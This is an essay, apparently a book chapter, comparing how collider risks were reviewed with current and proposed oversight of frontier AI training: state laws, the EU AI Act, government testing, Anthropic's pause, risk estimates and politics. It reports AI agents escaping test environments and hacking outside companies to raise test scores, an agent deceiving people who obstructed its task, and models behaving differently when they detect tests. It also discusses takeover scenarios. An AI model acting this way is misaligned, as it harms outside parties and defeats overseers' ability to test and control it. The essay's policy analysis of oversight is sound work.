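People have described several ways a frontier AI model could cause human extinction. The model might develop aims its developers did not intend, outperform people at hacking and research, and resist being switched off. Or someone might use a model to design a biological weapon. A person who finds these scenarios far-fetched can still accept the comparison with colliders, because the disasters feared from colliders were also far-fetched.

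Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects part of the comparison in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The collider risk was different, because no amount of care at Brookhaven could have changed whether strangelets can exist. A collider reviewer could recommend little beyond running the machine, not running it or starting gently, whereas an AI reviewer could ask the developer to make the model safer.

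A reviewer of AI models would also have more than one chance to intervene. A review before training can prevent a dangerous model from existing, but the reviewer has only the company's plans and its results from earlier models to go on. Once training ends, the reviewer can test the model before the company's staff use it, perhaps to build its successor. The last chance to intervene is before the company releases the model to customers.

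Reviewing a model only at release can be too late. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Nothing suggests that these incidents endangered humanity, but in each case a model did something its developer had not intended, and no customer was involved.

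### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Large developers regularly send the same office summaries of their assessments of the risk from using their models internally.

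Under California's SB 53, the developer writes the framework, assesses the risk and decides whether to involve outsiders, though it must disclose the extent to which it involved them. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot use the law to forbid a training run or a release.

The law firm Goodwin (2025) calls an earlier California bill, SB 1047, a stricter version of SB 53. Before training a model, developers would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. They also could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would still not have needed anyone's permission to train. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

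New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The main difference is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules as well as receive reports, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This gives New York permanent staff whose job includes frontier AI, which no government had for colliders. They could learn enough from the reports to ask good questions, but the act gives them no power to stop a model.

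Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside checking. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The act sets rules on the auditor's access to information and on publishing the results. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the other duties, which include publishing reports before deployment and giving the state periodic summaries of the risks from internal use.

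The auditor's independence is limited because, as in corporate accounting, the company being audited hires the auditor. The audit is also narrow. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors check whether the developer complies with the act. Since the developer writes its own safety framework, it could presumably set a lenient standard, follow it and pass. A developer could also train and release a model between two audits. Even so, an annual audit would catch a company that ignored its own promises, and neither Brookhaven nor CERN had to submit its catastrophe assessments to any such check.

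Illinois may eventually accept federal oversight in place of its own. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must identify any federal rules, including audit rules, that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and that complying with them can then satisfy the corresponding Illinois duties. No federal statute yet requires such audits.

### The European Union's powers over the market

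The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its offices are. The strictest duties cover models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can happen before training finishes. Companies can easily measure the computing used in training, but the threshold may miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently with less.

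Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. They normally do the testing themselves. Under a voluntary code of practice, they should bring in outside evaluators in most cases, but they can choose the evaluators. The Commission can also evaluate a model if it lacks information or suspects a systemic risk, and can appoint independent experts to do this. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a danger, so an evaluation can start without the developer's agreement.

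The Commission may then request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. CERN's host states can likewise only "request" that it suspend operations. But a company that refuses the Commission risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026.

Europe's power to forbid is therefore the strongest of any arrangement here, but it applies to what companies sell. The act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A developer could train a model in the United States, use it only in its own offices there, and largely avoid the Commission's authority.

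### Government laboratories that test by invitation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, employs specialists who test frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Developers do not choose the testers but can refuse them access. Hiring these specialists solved the problem of competence, but the institute lacks a regulator's usual authority and has no statutory power to demand access to a model or delay it.

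Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2026 NIST received a part in a larger federal scheme under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409. The scheme works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency and NIST build a classified test of how good a model is at cyberattack and defence.
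2. The director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to count as "covered".
3. Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners.

An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The order also states that it should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, in a passage quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. So if the agencies found something alarming on day 29, they could warn the company and try to persuade it, but the order would not let them stop the release. Kennedy's 1963 order, by contrast, required the President's approval for the riskiest experiments. Its successor, NSC-25, binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover private training runs.

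The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the scheme because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes adding assessors from research centres that already work for the Department of Defense. These centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers. This would provide assessors who know the subject but have no stake in the result, which Brookhaven never managed to find.

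Outsiders have had little chance to judge how well the scheme works. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Participation was also incomplete at first, as Meta had not signed an agreement by June, when OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting models (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026).

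An earlier American order came closer to a check before training. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies report planned training runs above 10^26 operations, along with the results of their safety tests. The order gave the government notice before a run began but did not require companies to get permission. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

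### The arrangements against the five marks

| Arrangement | Sponsor does not choose reviewers | Sponsor does not control the trigger | Legal basis | Power to delay or forbid | Fresh look after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No: outside evaluators are optional | In part: the law says when reports are due, but no review follows automatically | Yes | No: fines only | In part: a new report, by the developer |
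| Illinois SB 315 | In part: independent, but the developer hires them | Yes: every year from 2028 | Yes | No: fines only | In part: at the next annual audit |
| EU AI Act | In part: the developer tests, and the Commission can appoint experts | Largely: a computing threshold, plus the Commission's own evaluations | Yes | In part: over the European market | Largely: the duties continue after release |
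| American federal testing | Yes: government agencies | In part: the NSA decides which models count, and companies decide whether to take part | In part: a presidential order | No | Unknown: the framework was unpublished in September |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes: government staff | No: the developer grants access | None that compels a test | No | In part: when developers offer new versions |

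Most laws that require a review let the developer choose the reviewer. Government testers aren't chosen by the developer, but they can test a model only when invited. Only the EU can both require a review by law and appoint the reviewers itself, and it is too early to know how readily the Commission will use that power.

### What the companies impose on themselves

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, although nothing had gone wrong. No collider laboratory appears to have done anything similar. Anthropic wants the time to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable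 models to safety projects. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

Anthropic is also experimenting with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. The wait applies to internal use, the stage at which outside reviewers have the least access. The worry is that each model could help build a stronger one faster than people can check the results. The wait gives staff some time to find problems in a model before they rely on it to build the next one.

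These steps set the company back. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls a six-week pause "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

As a form of review, the delay has the same weakness as the safety panels at Brookhaven and CERN, because the sponsor decided when to stop, what to fix and what counted as good enough. Anthropic has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who have access to the company much like an employee's. They could notice a problem during training, long before an annual auditor would. But Anthropic adopted the arrangement voluntarily, and no law gives the evaluators power to halt a run.

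The industry as a whole has promised less. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. As written, the accord covers training as well as release. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, but it creates no legal duty. A board committee also still answers to the company, much as CERN's Scientific Policy Committee answers to its Council.

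### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei does not think voluntary steps are enough. He proposes federal legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026), the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The government would also be able to block risky training, a power that none of the American or European arrangements provides.

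Anthropic wants a wait of two or three months but is trying out only two weeks itself. A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law would hold them all back equally, so the two positions are less inconsistent than they look. The difference does suggest that self-restraint can achieve little by itself, since other companies will probably do less than one that favors a longer wait.

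In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June that the government should block or reverse releases that fail safety standards. In October a leaked draft from Anthropic suggested a threshold for using that power. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that officials could block a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, the same figures California uses to define catastrophic risk. The threshold specifies how large the harm must be, but a reviewer would also need to know how likely it must be, because nobody can rule out every way in which a model might contribute to 50 injuries. Kent asked for a limit on the probability of catastrophe from collider experiments for the same reason.

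A law like this could meet all five marks if the government or another independent body chose the evaluators and if each new or substantially changed model required a new review. Letting developers pick their own evaluators would repeat the main weakness of the Illinois audits. Amodei also runs one of the companies that such a law would regulate, so legislators have reason to ask someone else to check the details. He opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

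### Ordinary companies in several countries

AI developers have no treaty immunity like CERN's. They are ordinary companies, and a legislature can require them to admit inspectors or apply for a licence, as legislatures already do with drug makers and reactor operators. Under current law no regulator has authority over training, but Congress and the President could pass a statute creating a reviewer with all five marks for the American developers. The lack of a regulator is therefore a much weaker obstacle than it was at CERN.

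No country has authority over all the developers. When the LHC started, no other laboratory had a comparable machine, so a decision to stop it would have stopped the experiment everywhere. If the US government stopped a training run at one company, it would have to stop several others, and it has no authority over developers in China. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The EU can bar any developer's model from its market, but it cannot prevent another country from allowing the training.

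A training run is also easier to conceal than a collider. The LHC sits in a 27-kilometre tunnel that CERN spent years building in full view. A data centre may look much the same from outside whether it is training a model or serving customers, so a foreign inspector would need access to the computers or their records. An international reviewer would have to verify what was running as well as judge whether it was safe.

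The United States and China have not announced a shared reviewer, a common trigger for review or a right to inspect each other's training runs. Their leaders' September 2026 summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The channel could help contain an accident, but it operates after something has gone wrong.

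## The other four obstacles in AI: expertise, probability, constituency and precedent

The lack of a regulator is easier to fix for AI than it was for CERN, because a legislature that wanted a reviewer for AI training could create one. The other four obstacles are expertise, probability, constituency and precedent. AI companies have at times claimed sole expertise, much as physicists did.

### The claim that only the industry can judge

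In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told NBC's *Meet the Press* that AI companies should set reasonable boundaries for themselves. "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible," he said, adding that nobody in government could get it right (quoted in Futurism). Fortune (2023) reported that Schmidt expected any early government rules to be too restrictive and preferred an agreement among the main companies to avoid a "race to the bottom".

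Schmidt's argument holds only if people who understand AI stay in the industry, and many have left. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. He led alignment research at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and now runs a nonprofit research centre (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Such careers raise worries about divided loyalty, but they also let governments hire people who know how developers build these models, whereas there was no collider safety agency for physicists who left CERN to join.

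Outside evaluators have since learned a good deal about AI models. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two of OpenAI's models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and no defenders on the network. In another report that month, it found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which deprives overseers of one of their best sources of evidence. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano has described another of the institute's evaluations, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude tried to deceive people who stood in the way of its task.

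The evaluators' main handicap is limited access, because developers decide what to show them and when. More access would help, but it would not solve another problem that Christiano raised in a November lecture. Models can detect when they are being tested, and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want, as Gibbs reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026). The developers' own staff face the same problem. Collider physicists did not have it, because a strangelet would behave the same way whether or not anyone was watching.

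The developers' claim to sole competence is also weaker than the physicists' was. Specialists at Brookhaven and CERN had a well-tested theory of particle collisions and could calculate from it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the audience at the same lectures that nobody knows how to keep an AI more intelligent than people under control. Christiano told Patel that the field's methods of assessing risk are probably too immature to show when things are starting to go wrong. Developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but some of the leading insiders say they don't know the answer to the question that would matter most to a reviewer.

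Even if the developers did know, they would have no special authority to decide what risk other people should bear. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates this with a taxi ride. A drawbridge starts to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver may be the best judge of whether the car can make it, but the passengers are entitled to refuse. In 1942, Arthur Compton did not give the president of the University of Chicago the chance to refuse.

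### High figures from the people who build it

Collider physicists put the probability of disaster close to zero, so independent review seemed unnecessary. In AI, some of the highest estimates come from people who work for the developers.

Christiano opened his lectures by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers raced ahead without precautions. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

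Others have given similar figures. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote in September that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. That month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post, and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss such numbers, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

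Surveys also find considerable concern beyond a few prominent people. In 2023, researchers surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", giving a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

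Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that such surveys promote the idea they are supposed to measure. The article reported critics' worry that speculative scenarios distract from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replied in its *FAQ* that the wording mattered little. The survey used four versions of the question, and three produced a median of 5 percent and one a median of 10 percent.

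Estimates can depend much more on who answers than on how the question is worded. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' figure. According to the 2026 paper on that event, much of the difference comes from self-selection, since people who are already worried are more likely to attend.

These numbers are personal judgments, as Shendruk (2026) complains in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, and none of them is a risk bound. Jaffe and colleagues, by contrast, derived their limits for RHIC from the age of the Moon and the number of collisions on its surface, and a critic could check each step. The AI figures also change as people repeat them. The Anthropic researcher wrote "within the next decade", but Shendruk restates the prediction as a more than 10 percent chance of destruction by 2030.

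Still, such a judgment can be broken into parts. Christiano also puts the chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, at about one in three within a year if development does not slow. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the two figures together imply very roughly a 30 percent chance that its arrival would lead to a takeover that year. A sceptic can dispute either the chance that superintelligence comes so soon or the chance that people would lose control of it.

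The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani mainly dispute the first. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will take much longer to adapt. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano became more worried partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Mathematics is the clearest example of a field with checkable answers, so how alarming those results are depends largely on whether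 such progress carries over to open-ended tasks.

A government can see that a review is worthwhile without settling this dispute. Even if the Anthropic researcher's figure of 10 percent over a decade were a thousand times too high, the chance of extinction would be 1 in 10,000, or 800,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Kent doubted that a government would have accepted even 120 expected deaths for RHIC.

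High estimates create a new difficulty for a reviewer. A collider panel with a strict limit on acceptable risk could probably have approved the machine after further analysis. If an AI reviewer adopted a limit of one in a million and accepted anything like these estimates, it would have to refuse every frontier model until the evidence improved. Developers, and governments that want the technology, therefore have more to fear from a strict reviewer than CERN did.

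### Tegmark's "Compton constant" and the missing cosmic rays

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark asked AI companies to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, instead of relying on personal judgment. He and three students at MIT called this probability the "Compton constant". "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," Tegmark said of the companies, as quoted by PC Gamer. He wanted several companies to agree on a method and each calculate the figure, because he thought a shared result would create political pressure for safety rules. His own estimate was 90 percent. Twenty years earlier, he and Nick Bostrom had put the yearly risk of a catastrophe caused by particle accelerators below 1 in a trillion.

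The name refers to Arthur Compton's account of the first atomic test. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, Compton said he had approved the test after calculating that the odds of a runaway reaction were slightly below one in three million. The figure in the 1959 interview, as Kent quotes it, was three in a million, nine times higher. Hans Bethe thought Compton had made the number up. Compton's figure is therefore a poor example of rigorous calculation, but it is still reasonable to ask companies to show their calculations.

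Under Tegmark's proposal, the sponsors would do the calculations, as they did at Brookhaven and CERN. A method shared among rivals would make it harder for one company to choose convenient assumptions. But all the companies want to build the technology, so they could still share a bias.

A bigger problem is that AI lacks the kind of natural safety record the LHC had. Collisions like the LHC's had occurred in nature for billions of years before anyone built the machine, but there is no comparable record of harmless minds that far surpass human beings. The nearest substitute is the record of earlier AI models, which supports only a very weak bound on the risk.

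Suppose that developers have released 100 frontier models, each with the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and none has done so. The chance of this record is (1 − *p*)^100. If *p* were 3 percent, that chance would be about 5 percent, so at the usual 95 percent confidence level the record excludes only risks above about 3 percent per model. Excluding a risk of one in a million would take about three million models released without a catastrophe.

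Even this assumes that the next model will resemble earlier ones, but developers build each new model to do things its predecessors could not. The LHC's defenders could cite cosmic rays with far more energy than the machine could produce, while AI developers can cite only models weaker than the next one. Tests cannot supply the missing evidence if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

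AI produces smaller failures, which a collider could not. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Safety engineers in other industries estimate the chance of a rare disaster partly from how often near misses occur. This might also work for AI if companies report these incidents fully and the worst failures develop from smaller ones.

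### Employees, voters and plaintiffs

AI employees have come much closer to asking for outside review than the physicists at RHIC and the LHC did. On 28 July 2026 a group of them published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the risk that automated AI research will outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. One version lists 1,171 signatures. Nolan (2026) gave a higher count on 29 July in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) quoted 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

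The statement's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Such tools might include ways to verify what a data centre is doing, which an international reviewer would need. The signatories asked for the option to slow down later, not for a reviewer or an immediate slowdown. That modest request probably helped attract signatures from people who disagree about how urgent the danger is.

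*Pacing the Frontier* resembles the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA from Paul Berg and other biologists. Berg's group both asked for rules and stopped work, whereas most of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories went on building more capable models. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, explained that no company was willing to stop on its own. More than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

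The public is concerned too. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported on an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC. It found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent too slowly. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted the government to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

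Job losses and electricity bills give ordinary people a personal reason to organise, which a small risk of extinction did not. In the November 2026 elections, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly that month and groups that favour safety rules did well, but that AI did not seem to decide many races beyond some local ones. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Transformer judged strong AI legislation much more likely as a result, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

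This coalition might achieve less for independent review than its size suggests. If a town blocks a data centre, the training run may just move to another town. A new Congress could also satisfy many of these voters with laws on jobs, children and electricity prices, while leaving the training of frontier models largely unchanged.

On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal (2026). The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on Californian laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Public Citizen, unlike the plaintiffs in the collider cases, has been suing companies and governments for decades. The defendants also lack the immunities that protected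 Brookhaven and CERN, so this case has a better chance of being decided on its merits. However, the plaintiffs are asking for a halt, so even a complete victory would not create a permanent reviewer.

Some of the most prominent demands for oversight come from the sponsors. Dario Amodei signed the employees' statement and later proposed a federal law with outside testing. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, he and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Their support gives the demand a standing that the LHC's critics never had, but it also gives the companies a chance to shape the rules.

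### Regulatory capture, antitrust and conflicting state rules

Brookhaven's director feared that a review would legitimise the idea that his machine was dangerous. That fear hardly applies to AI companies whose own leaders and staff publicly warn of catastrophe. Schmidt's worry that early rules would be too restrictive is closer to the physicists' fear of endless objections. The growth of pathogen rules over fifty years gives that worry some support.

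A newer objection is regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they are supposed to control. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November proposal, Axios reported in December. Large developers can spread the cost of auditors and evaluators over billions of dollars in revenue, while a smaller company trying to catch up might be unable to afford them. Requiring developers to wait before using a new model to help build the next one would instead hold back the leaders most.

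The history of colliders supports Sacks's suspicion of reviews that sponsors design for themselves, because the sponsors chose the reviewers, defined the questions and kept the power to decide. If capture is the danger, the natural response is to make the reviewer more independent, with its own budget and members the companies cannot pick, because having no reviewer leaves the companies with even more control.

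Antitrust law is a more practical obstacle. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, according to the Associated Press, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

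The suit may fail, but it shows a legal risk in the agreement among key players that Schmidt wanted in 2023. The more effectively rivals coordinate a delay without the government, the more their agreement resembles a cartel. If a law requires every developer to pass a review, each company can comply without agreeing on anything with its competitors. Companies that fear antitrust suits therefore have a reason to prefer a public reviewer to self-regulation.

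The companies also have reason to fear that each state will write different rules. So far the conflicts, such as New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents, are manageable. They would be more serious if several states gained the power to stop a model, because the strictest state could then decide for the whole country. A single federal reviewer would solve this, so the industry might accept stronger federal oversight in exchange for fewer state laws. It could also ask Congress to override the state laws without replacing them.

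### Rivals, theft and the next model

The comparison with physics is weakest on what a sponsor would lose by waiting. A late start at RHIC would have delayed knowledge about the early universe. The LHC cost €6.3 billion, whereas Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, mostly connected with data centres, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. Investors expect a return on the companies' spending, and a reviewer who held back a model for several months could greatly reduce that return.

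Governments also expect military advantages from AI, but they never expected any from strangelets. A Treasury official told reporters that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). China called the American companies' pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Each government can cite the other as a reason to keep going. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

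Rivalry between companies creates a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers would be safer if both waited for a review. If one waits, the other can take its customers by going ahead. If one goes ahead, the other loses even more by waiting. Each therefore does better by going ahead whatever its rival does, and both end up less safe than if they had waited. An enforceable rule changes this by requiring both to wait. CERN had no such rival, so its Council could have required a review without letting a competitor get ahead.

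Delay carries a further risk in AI, because thieves can copy a finished model. Christiano told Patel that if a developer built a very powerful model and held it back for safety reasons, someone might steal it or the methods behind it. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which could take six to twelve months, though he admits that few people share this view. If he is right, a reviewer would have to inspect a company's defences before ordering it to hold back a dangerous model. National security would also be a reason to delay developing new training methods, since an adversary can't steal a method that nobody has developed.

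The hazard also changes with each new model. The 2008 study of the LHC still covers today's collisions because the machine has stayed within the energies studied. A safety case for an AI model may be out of date once the developer trains a successor or gives the same model new tools. A permanent reviewer would therefore have steady work, unlike a panel for colliders, but would have to work fast. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment risks at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the employees' statement that new models would significantly raise the stakes every couple of weeks. The American policy on dangerous pathogens normally allows reviewers 90 days for one experiment. By Carroll's estimate, AI developers would release about six rounds of more dangerous models in that time.
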